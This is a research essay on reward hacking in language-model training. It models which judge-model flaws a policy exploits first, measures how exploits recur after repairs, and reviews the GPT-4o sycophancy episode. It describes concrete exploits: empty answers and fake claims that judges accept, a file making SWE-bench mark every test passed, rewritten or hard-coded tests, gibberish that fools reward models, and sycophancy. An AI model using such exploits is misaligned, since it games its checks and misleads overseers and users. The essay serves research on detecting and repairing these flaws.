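N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and FPR is the judge model's false positive rate on those answers. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards for the pattern per step when training begins.

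In one run, for example, 2.1 percent of the policy's answers contained no mathematics and only claimed that an advanced algorithm had found the answer correct. The judge model accepted 61 percent of these answers, which gave an exposure of about 3.3 at 256 answers per step. The judge accepted 90 percent of answers that claimed unnamed theorems proved them correct, but the policy wrote these only 0.6 percent of the time, so their exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the algorithm claim first, as the higher exposure predicted.

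### The experiment

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved math problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one. Judge models used this way sometimes approve a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu and colleagues took 14 such patterns from earlier work and measured how often seven judge models accepted each one. The gold evaluation was a rule-based answer checker hidden from the policy.

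The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for exploitation to start in a short run. The researchers therefore replaced some of the policy's own correct answers with the patterns and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. As a result, a pattern's frequency no longer depended on how highly the judge models rated it.

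The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, three of them with an unseeded policy. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge model accepted had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two.

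False positive rates alone did much better at the easier task of separating patterns the policy exploited at some point from those it never exploited. When one pattern of each kind was compared, the exploited one had the higher false positive rate about 94 percent of the time and the higher exposure 97 percent of the time. Many patterns were easy to rule out because the judge models hardly ever accepted them. A developer who only wants to know which flaws are dangerous can learn most of this by auditing the judge model, but predicting the order in which the policy will find them also requires sampling the policy.

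Seeding all 14 patterns meant replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. In six other runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked the two patterns differently. The table shows one run from each pair.

| Pattern | Share of policy's answers | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
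|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an advanced algorithm | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Claim about unnamed theorems | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Claim about unnamed theorems | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a separate experiment in which Egashira and colleagues found something similar with planted errors. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the rewarded feature, multiplied by how much that feature raised its reward. Rewarding wrong answers that contained the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When another feature earned a reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit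 it.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge model only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, the policy did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely reason is the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same problem. In a group of eight, if the judge model accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer pushes the policy with a strength of

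√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The judge models accepted roughly 20 percent of answers to hard problems, which gives about 1.9. They accepted roughly 65 percent on easy ones, which gives about 0.7. An undeserved reward on a hard problem therefore counted for well over twice as much. A pattern also gains ground only if the judge model accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, and on easy problems even a 60 percent false positive rate is no advantage. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

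Easy tasks don't always protect against reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a small Llama model earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". Half its answers contained the word after 38 steps when the stated task was nearly impossible, 47 when it was trivial, and 77 when it was hard but learnable. The results probably differ from Lyu and colleagues' because the bonus was added to the task reward, so the model could still gain from it when it had nothing left to learn about the task. Lyu and colleagues' judge models gave a correct answer and an accepted exploit the same reward, so a policy that could already solve the problem gained nothing by cheating.

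### Blocking the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected, as if a developer had repaired it. When they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, the policy first exploited the same pattern as in the original run. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, it exploited another one, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four outcomes. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had a false positive rate of 30 percent when the judge model was already accepting 26 percent of all answers, so using it gave the policy almost no advantage.

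The exploits that appeared 10 or 20 steps after a repair came from the same 14 patterns, and the researchers had measured every pattern's exposure before training. The switch to a new exploit looks like adaptive exploitation, but it shows only that more than one pattern on the list was usable.

Starting exposure didn't predict what happened after the first exploit. In six runs, another pattern spread later, and each time it had a higher false positive rate than the first. Once most of the policy's answers use the same exploit, they are compared mainly with each other, so only a pattern that the judge model accepts even more often can spread. In three of the two-pattern runs, the replacement had started with an exposure of only 0.9 to 1.5. In another two-pattern run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern with the higher false positive rate, so the first exploit remained.

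### Discovery curves from a fixed list

Exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before Lyu and colleagues counted them as exploited. Suppose a pattern needs R rewards to take off and collects them at a constant rate equal to its exposure, x. It then takes off at step

t = R / x

The researchers' fit to the first exploits, log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x (natural logarithms), is close to this form. It gives earlier dates than R = 500 does because the policy produces a pattern more often as training reinforces it.

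| Exposure per step | Onset if 500 rewards are needed | Onset by the researchers' fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | step 100 | step 54 |
| 0.5 | step 1,000 | step 575 |
| 0.05 | step 10,000 | step 6,200 |

Only the first row is within the range of the data. No exploit in the main runs had an exposure below 1.92, and training always stopped at 300 steps.

If a judge model had four flaws at each of these exposures, a developer who needed 500 rewards per flaw would see four exploits near step 100, four more near step 1,000 and the last four near step 10,000. The policy would seem to keep inventing new tricks, even though its learning method and the judge model's flaws had stayed the same. Continued discovery of exploits therefore doesn't prove adaptation. If the exposures were distributed differently, a fixed list of flaws could produce either curve in the Dynalize log, the one that flattened for stories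 or the one that kept climbing for counseling.

In the example, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of exploits, so the curve flattens when plotted against ordinary training steps. Even that isn't guaranteed. In another experiment by Prime Intellect, a word that began in 7.81 percent of a model's stories took 11 steps to reach half of them once it earned a reward, and a word that began in 0.31 percent took 45. The rarer word was 25 times less common but took only about four times as long. If a pattern's frequency multiplies by the same factor at every step, each tenfold drop in starting frequency delays it by a fixed number of steps. A fixed list with flaws spread evenly across powers of ten would then yield new exploits at a constant rate, which is exactly what the adaptive hypothesis predicts. (Neither rule fits all of Prime Intellect's data. A word at 0.16 percent hadn't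 quite reached half the stories after 100 steps.)

These calculations also assume that using one exploit doesn't prevent a model from using another. That assumption failed in Lyu and colleagues' runs, because an answer that consists only of "{" can't also consist only of "Thought process:". Each run produced one or two exploits at most. A model will produce a long sequence of exploits only if they can appear in the same answer, as padding and flattery can, or if repairs to the judge keep removing the dominant exploit.

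The order and timing of discoveries are more informative than their number. If a pattern with an exposure of 0.05 starts spreading rapidly at step 200 while others with exposures near 2 haven't increased, something has probably made it much more common or more acceptable since training began. Small deviations mean little, because the researchers' 90 percent prediction windows ran from about half the expected step to nearly twice it, and the first exploits in the two-pattern runs arrived at 62 to 73 percent of the expected step. An experimenter would also have to remeasure exposure during training, because a pattern with a higher false positive rate can take over later even when the list is fixed.

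The training procedure also affects timing. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models could cheat on coding problems. The same starting policy began to cheat at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and runs with identical settings also differed by chance. A higher initial rate of cheating didn't always mean an earlier onset. The paper's simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted when cheating would reach half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, under eight training procedures that weren't in those ten runs. Its typical error was 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the target procedure. The simulator doesn't distinguish one exploit from another, but a version that did could predict when each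 exploit would appear if a model drew on a fixed list.

### Whether learning one exploit makes others likelier

The policy would discover exploits faster if learning one made it produce others that had never earned a reward. Every exposure on the list would rise at the same time, and patterns would become common much earlier than predicted.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. Each model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could edit both its solution file and the file that tested the solution, so it could pass by rewriting the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 percent happened to cheat. Several models that had been honest then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though Llama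 3.1 8B still didn't. One model cheated in 96 percent of its final answers.

Fine-tuning also influenced which exploit the policy learned. A model fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, while one trained only by reinforcement learning changed the target number to one it could reach. This fits the exposure account, in which a policy tends to learn the exploits it already produces.

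Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The models could see a few of the tests but couldn't edit them, and they sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected outputs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent for one model and from 4 to 41 percent for another. Neither had been rewarded for hard-coding answers in this way. Some of the rise could come from the models solving fewer problems honestly, but that alone would raise the share from 3 to 38 percent only if the model lost about 95 percent of its honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular trick.

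The amount of transfer depends heavily on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 13 types of coding exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35 percent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used them in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent, so the models differed much more in their tendency to use exploits than in their ability to find them. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a variety of hackable coding tasks and found that the hacking carried over to tasks with a different structure.

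Transfer may also extend beyond code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Sycophancy is closer than code gaming to exploiting human raters, though the model did not have to fool a rater in either case.

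Unrewarded patterns can change for reasons other than a disposition to cheat. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, "iron" became 20 percentage points more common, apparently because the model had switched to adventure stories in which a weekday sounded less odd.

Other testbeds provide more evidence about when a single exploit appears. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, which adds a bonus for one known bias to a judge model's score. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessing phrases in health advice and step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task, and in two of eight settings it never began. It began earlier for biases that tended to accompany good answers, probably because training for quality made them more common too.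 This is another way for exposure to rise without any adaptation. Each main run had only one planted bias, so these runs can't show whether one exploit leads to another. Using CATCH, a testbed with planted loopholes in coding tasks, Lyu and colleagues report that the model's initial tendency to cheat and the difficulty of earning an honest reward both affect when cheating emerges.

### Applying the method to human raters

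A version with human raters would start from a list of errors they might miss, such as an altered quotation, an arithmetic slip in a table, or a confident statement about something the source leaves open. Experimenters would plant each error in otherwise good answers, mix these with sound ones, and record how often raters accepted each type. Wen and colleagues' human false positive rates cover all wrong answers together, so they don't show how often raters miss each type. Experts would then count how often the starting policy makes each error, and the experimenters would write down the order in which they expect the model to find the flaws before training begins.

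Collecting 100 judgments for each of 14 errors, at three minutes per judgment, would take only 70 hours. With 100 judgments, a false positive rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is accurate enough when exposures differ by a factor of two or more. Experimenters might not need to seed the errors, since language models already make plausible mistakes far more often than they answer a mathematics problem with a bracket.

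Since the policy would train against a reward model, the experimenters should also measure that model's false positive rate for each error. If the raters' rates and the reward model's rates predict different orders, the order in which exploits appear would show whether the policy was exploiting the raters' errors or errors that the reward model added.

False positive rates also change. Raters who see the same planted error repeatedly will start to look for it, so experimenters would need fresh raters for each measurement. The rates can rise as the policy's mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge model correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one.

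Rare errors are hard to measure in advance. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, but a pattern absent from that sample could still have had an exposure of up to 0.19. According to their fit, such a pattern could start increasing rapidly around step 1,600. EleutherAI developed a method for estimating the probability of exploits too rare to sample directly, but the method's estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude.

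The experiment by Lyu and colleagues also used one small policy and patterns already described by other researchers. A larger policy might find patterns outside the 14, or tailor its answers to a particular rater, in which case no pattern would have a single false positive rate. An incomplete list limits repairs as well as predictions. In simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the rate of hacking stayed high when an audit found only a small share of the exploits and only those were corrected. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that policies trained against realistic regulations, unlike those trained on planted loopholes, kept adapting after each exploit was closed. An unlisted exploit has no measured exposure, so its appearance could mean either that the policy had adapted or that the list was incomplete.

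## The cost of finding each new exploit after repairs

Developers who repair exploits as they find them need to know how hard the next one will be to find. An experimenter can measure this by having an attacker search for an exploit, recording the effort in hours, model calls or money, repairing the exploit, and starting the search again. If the effort rises with successive repairs, that is evidence that the exploitation is bounded, whereas level effort is evidence that it is adaptive.

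Suppose the first exploit takes 5 hours to find. If the cost doubles after each repair, 315 hours buy six exploits, and another 315 hours aren't quite enough for a seventh. If the cost stays at 5 hours, 315 hours buy 63. In general, if the first exploit costs c and each repair multiplies the cost by g, then n exploits cost

c × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

Even a 10 percent rise per repair (g = 1.1) would cut the number from 63 to 20.

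It is hard to tell from a few repairs whether exploits are running out. Suppose there are only 20 exploits, all equally easy to find, and an attacker searching at random takes 5 hours on average to find the first. After k repairs, the next exploit takes an average of 5 × 20/(20 − k) hours. That is 100 hours for the last exploit but only 5.9 after three repairs, barely more than for the first. Search times also vary by chance. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, the second exploit will take more than twice as long as the first about a third of the time, even when the two are equally hard to find.

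### Repairing benchmarks

The clearest evidence that each new exploit takes more effort to find after repairs comes from benchmarks that test AI agents on tasks such as fixing software or using a website, and usually score the results with a program. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for eight types of flaw, and write an exploit that scores well without doing any of the tasks. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, the exploits earned nearly perfect scores. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the exploit was a nine-line file that made the testing software report every test as passed.

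A second agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked again. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but new attacks got around most of the patches. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues continued with those four for three rounds of patching, and the share fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it reached zero.

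This favors bounded exploitation, but only for benchmarks that were already well designed, since the researchers chose the four because the first patch had held. On several of the others, the agent and the program that scores it run in the same environment, and Wang and colleagues say fixing this requires a redesign. Some rater weaknesses may be similar. For example, warning customers about dishonest chatbots won't help them much if only the chatbot can see the product specifications.

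The share of hackable tasks is also an imperfect measure of the cost of finding an exploit. A single flaw can expose every task in a benchmark, so repairing it can sharply reduce the share. When an attacker finds nothing, the experiment gives only a lower limit on the cost of finding the next exploit.

That limit applies to one attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for wrong patches that the tests would accept. He confirmed that a patch was wrong by running it and the reference fix and checking whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4 percent of the tasks. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs. A benchmark that one attacker can no longer exploit may therefore still be easy for another to exploit,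 so a rise in the effort needed to find each exploit is most informative when the attacker is at least as capable as the policy in training. Repairs can still hold up against a strong model. Rajan cites a project in which repeated attack and repair lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

### New exploits that earn less

In a different kind of experiment, repairs barely reduced the number of exploits but greatly reduced how much they raised scores. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, studied rubrics, weighted lists of what a good answer should contain and avoid. A language model wrote medical tasks and a rubric for each, and a judge model used the rubric to score answers. Nearly all of these rubrics were exploitable. Many gave credit for mentioning a topic, so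 an answer could earn credit by naming everything on the list without saying anything useful about it.

An adversary model read each rubric and tried to write an answer that scored as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The adversary won unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher. After a win, a repair step proposed new rubric items and kept only those that favored the honest answer over the exploit.

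During one training run, Dai and colleagues patched rubrics in 293 cases, and the adversary found a new exploit in 247 (84 percent). Judging by this figure alone, the patches did little to make exploits harder to find.

The adversary beat 2,796 rubrics before the policy trained on the tasks, and the repair step then rewrote them. After the rewrite, the exploits' average lead over the honest answers fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The adversary still won on 78 percent of these tasks, partly because an exploit could score slightly below the honest answer and still count as a win.

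The number of exploits and the damage they do can therefore move in opposite directions. By the rule in the earlier sycophancy example, training multiplies the odds of an exploit over an honest answer by e^(β × lead). For example, if β is 10 and an exploit starts in 1 percent of answers, training raises it to 43 percent with a lead of 0.43, but to only 1.1 percent with a lead of 0.01. Twenty new exploits with the smaller lead would do less damage than one with the larger, assuming that each bad answer is equally harmful. But a small lead only slows exploitation. At 43 times the optimization strength, the weaker exploit would also reach 43 percent.

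The drop from 0.43 to 0.01 probably overstates the effect of the repairs. Dai and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a fresh attack had a smaller lead than before, so they may have kept some rewrites only because the fresh attack was weak. The average also hides differences between tasks. The honest answer led by at least 0.20 on 22 percent of tasks, so the exploits must have led by an average of about 0.07 or more on the rest, and a policy could benefit from using them there.

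There is some evidence that the repairs improved the trained model. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, adding the adversary and the repairs raised the score from 0.506 to 0.533. The judge was again a language model.

It's also unclear how many of the 247 exploits were new kinds of exploit, because Dai and colleagues counted an exploit as new whenever the adversary won again, even if it used a similar trick. When they sorted 12,147 cases from several training runs, all of them fit into six categories. In a third of the cases, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no rubric item penalized, and 29 percent involved loosely worded items. The short list of categories suggests that exploitation is bounded, but almost any set of exploits would fit a short list if the categories were broad enough.

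### A hundred rounds of patches

The longest sequence of repairs comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, which used simulated regulations. The model being trained read a set of rules and proposed a plan, and another model simulated the outcome and scored it. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the researchers patched the rules and continued training. They ran five of these simulations for 100 rounds.

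| Regulations | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 |

Scores mostly peaked early, while the number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. As with the rubrics, later exploits were plentiful but earned less. Loopholes may have been running out in the salary-cap rules, but apparently not in the airline or patent rules.

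These totals don't show whether loopholes became harder to find. The standard setup used six proposals per round. If the long runs did the same, the policy made 3,000 proposals across the five simulations and found 219 loopholes, or about one for every 14 proposals. In the last round, one of the 30 proposals passed, while the average rate would predict about two. A difference that small could easily be chance. Counting the loopholes found in each block of ten rounds would give a much better answer.

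The researchers also pooled the loopholes from different search methods and closed the most common one in each of five rounds. Loopholes from reinforcement learning lasted much longer than those from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly combined and altered earlier plans. Yet a judge model estimated that both kinds needed about the same number of separate patches, so that estimate is a poor guide to how long a loophole will last.

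In another test, the policy took longer to find its first loophole when the penalties for bad outcomes were up to 20 times larger. But it eventually found nearly as many of the known loopholes as with the original penalties. A developer who measured only the time to the first loophole would have thought the rules much safer than they were.

### Repairs that don't work

If a repair fails, the attacker can reuse the same exploit with almost no effort. An experimenter who believes the repair worked may record this as a new exploit that took little effort to find, which makes exploitation look adaptive.

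Repairs can fail or introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits he had found, and 61.9 percent of the tests he could check rejected the correct reference fix. In one run, a judge model rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one of the repairs worked.

Repairs failed less obviously in the simulated regulations, where many patches prohibited the wording of a plan but left the loophole open. In the patent and credit-card simulations, the policy reworded its plans to comply and kept using the same mechanism, so some of the later "distinct" loopholes may be earlier ones reworded. Most of the faults that Baldo and colleagues logged after retraining their reward model also resembled earlier ones.

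Testers can check a repair by retrying the old exploit before they search for a new one, and by confirming that the repaired system still accepts right answers. They also need to check that the exploits attackers claim are real. When Rajan didn't show the attacker any of the reference fix, 31 percent of the patches that passed the tests matched that fix. Counting these patches as exploits would have made exploits look easier to find than they were.

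### How much effort attackers have reported

Few of these results can be converted directly into money or hours. Wang and colleagues report the share of tasks they could hack. Dai and colleagues count cases and say that each training run used four high-end GPUs, but those GPUs also trained the policy, so the figure doesn't show how much computing each exploit took. The table combines the effort researchers report with the number of successes.

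| Attack | Effort | Successes | Effort per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on software tasks | $1.43 | 11 hackable tasks | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same tasks, two runs | $3.32 | 28 and 14 hackable tasks | $0.08 |
| Adversary on patched rubrics | 293 attempts, if one per case | 247 exploits | 1.2 attempts |
| Policy trained on simulated regulations | 3,000 proposals, if six per round | 219 loopholes | 14 proposals |
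| Audit team limited to prompting | Over 70 hours | At most 7 exploits | At least 10 hours |
| Coding agent on scientific tasks | Up to 61 hours | None | Unknown |

The audit team searched for the 52 exploits that Marks and colleagues had trained into their model. The software and scientific tasks come from Rajan. The dollar amounts cover only the attacker's model calls, and checking the patches added $4.18 across all the attacks.

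Only the rubric and regulation results were measured after repairs, so no row shows how many hours or dollars it took to find each successive exploit. The rows also use units that are too different to compare. In the software rows, an "exploit" is one hackable task, and many tasks might share a weakness.

Repairing tasks cost more than attacking them in Rajan's experiment. One run of the repair process cost $5.57 and fixed one task, and another cost $3.60 and fixed two. Per repaired task, that is roughly 14 to 43 times what Sonnet 4's attack cost per hackable task. A file mix-up also led the cheaper run to write tests against the wrong exploits. Human repairs take longer. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. One-shot attacks by Sonnet 5.5 then succeeded on 23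 of 100 tasks he sampled from the new version. Even if the supply of exploits is limited, a developer may run out of money for repairs before fixing them all.

### Why training can find what a red team misses

A red team is a group of people or models that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. If a red team finds an exploit in 10 hours, finding one takes at most 10 hours of that kind of work. A training run may still find an exploit even if the team finds none in 60 hours.

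Rajan gave a coding agent up to an hour on each scientific task to find a way of fooling the program that graded its results. It failed on all 61 tasks it finished. He then submitted correct results that he had corrupted in simple ways, such as changing their scale or replacing numbers with missing values. This exposed flaws in five of 40 graders, including four that the agent had attacked without success. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full credit when the locations it was supposed to grade were missing.

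Training can also try far more answers than people can. The policies in Baldo and colleagues' experiment wrote 102,400 answers in 200 steps. A person writing one every ten minutes would need about 17,000 hours to produce as many. If an exploit appears once in every 10,000 answers, a team that samples 500 has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it. A training run of 102,400 answers would reward it about ten times and make it more common each time.

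Training can also help a model find new loopholes. In the main set of simulated regulations, which researchers based on real rules with known loopholes, a trained model found loopholes matching 61 percent of the historical patches after 60 proposals. The same model without training matched 43 percent when researchers gave it an updated list of patches each round. On fictional regulations, however, drawing 60 plans from the untrained model worked better than training.

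In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise its score from a leading reward model. The attacker wrote answers, and a fixed code replaced each word or word fragment with another before the reward model scored the resulting nonsense. Random text averaged −3.4 and ordinary answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.5, but the attacker's gibberish reached 43.8. All 800 of its test outputs outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answers.

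No attentive rater would approve of this text. The attack shows that reinforcement learning can find reward-model errors that random search misses, but the effort needed to find them doesn't help us estimate how much it would take to fool a person.

Developers can also use attacks like this for adversarial training, retraining the reward model to give the attacker's outputs low scores. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attacker by Bukharin and colleagues (2025) that wrote readable answers and looked for ones that the target reward model scored highly but other reward models did not. This is a sensible way to find mistakes peculiar to one reward model. But if raters share a bias, every reward model trained on their judgments may learn it, and comparing the models' scores won't reveal it. Repairs based on such comparisons could therefore make exploits of the reward model rarer without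 fixing the raters' own weaknesses.

A red team can also find exploits that training never will. Lyu and colleagues had to add their exploits to the policy's fine-tuning data because the original policy almost never produced them, though a person might think of such an exploit in minutes. For a particular policy, the most relevant measure of effort is the number of answers it writes between a repair and its next exploit.

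### Measuring the cost with human raters

All these attacks targeted programs, reward models or judge models. To measure the effort needed to exploit people, an experimenter would need tasks with known answers, and writers paid to produce wrong answers that raters accept. Wen and colleagues' reading and programming tasks would be a reasonable start. Recording effort is practical, since AI companies sometimes report how many hours testers spent trying to get past a model's safeguards against misuse.

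Training an attacker directly on human ratings would take a lot of rater time. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed 512 scores for each training step, which would take almost 26 rater-hours at three minutes per rating. People who write the answers themselves can manage with far fewer ratings, because they can think about why a previous attempt failed.

Raters may accept a wrong answer out of carelessness, so one success isn't enough to establish an exploit. Writers should describe the pattern behind each success, and other people should use that pattern in new answers. About 100 judgments would show whether raters accept these answers roughly 20 percentage points more often than ordinary wrong ones. At three minutes each, the judgments take 5 rater-hours, or 10 with an equal number of right answers mixed in.

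The experimenter should record this checking time separately from the search time. Suppose writers need 1 hour to find the first exploit, 2 hours for the next and 4 for the one after, and each check takes 10 hours. The search time doubles with each exploit, but the total looks almost flat because it goes from 11 hours to 12 to 14.

A repair might warn raters about a pattern or give them a tool that detects it. Each round needs new raters, who should receive all the earlier warnings. The experimenter should also retest some old exploits, because raters can easily forget parts of a long list of warnings. Raters should keep judging correct answers too. If they start to reject more of them, the repair may have made them warier without making them better at spotting mistakes.

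Practice can also make exploits easier for the writers to find, and fatigue can make them harder to find. A baseline would have new writers in every round attack raters who have received no warnings. If exploits become harder to find only against the warned raters, the repairs are the likely reason.

One workable rule is to count an exploit as new if successfully repairing the old ones doesn't protect against it. Suppose a warning about invented quotations makes raters reject them. Invented statistics count as the same exploit if the warning also makes raters catch them, and as a new one if warned and unwarned raters accept them equally often. The experimenter would have to decide beforehand how large a difference is meaningful, and the rule works only if the first repair succeeded.

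Even a careful experiment needs several writers per round. If finding an exploit depends on luck as described earlier, six rounds with one writer each would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in search time only if that time more than doubled after each repair. With four independent writers per round, the experiment could detect a rise of roughly 50 percent per repair. If every search took 5 hours, this would require about 120 writer-hours, plus up to 240 rater-hours to check the results. If search time started at 5 hours and rose by 50 percent per repair, the writers would need about 415 hours.

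## User votes as the training signal: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, two AI companies faced criticism over models that were too good at pleasing ordinary users. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Both episodes are useful evidence because the raters were real people, although neither company meant to run an experiment.

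### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the April update. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The reward in reinforcement learning combined several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

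OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

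OpenAI's checks before the launch had given mixed results. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI tracked ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against a few testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it now says was wrong.

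The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It counted the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model trained to win approval should do well on it. Testing on new users protects against overfitting to the users whose ratings trained the model, but it doesn't help if both groups like being agreed with.

People may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it when it is repeated. OpenAI says in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The counseling replies that kept opening with "Okay" had a similar fault.

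### How harmless changes can add up

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The e^(βr) rule from the earlier sycophancy example shows how this could happen. Suppose the combined reward scores an agreeing answer 0.16 points below a correcting one, and the model endorses false beliefs in 20 percent of its answers before training. At β = 10, training cuts that to about 5 percent. Now suppose each of three changes adds 0.07 points to the score for agreement. Any one of them alone leaves agreement 0.09 points behind, and training still cuts sycophancy to 9 percent. All three together put agreement 0.05 points ahead, and training raises sycophancy to 29 percent. A developer who tests the changes one at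 a time would see a modest cost each time and no sign that the direction was about to reverse. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI gives no weights for its reward signals in either post.)

The thumbs ratings may have been more biased than ordinary training labels, because a ChatGPT user who rates a correction is often the person it corrects. Sharma and colleagues asked people to compare corrections with sycophantic answers to somebody else's misconception, and expected this distance to make the judgments more reliable.

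### Whether the episode favors bounded exploitation

In some ways, the GPT-4o case looks bounded. Sycophancy was already a known weakness. Sharma and colleagues had found it in five AI assistants, including GPT-4. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged its answer. After the update reached the public, OpenAI took only about three days to recognize the fault and two more to remove it.

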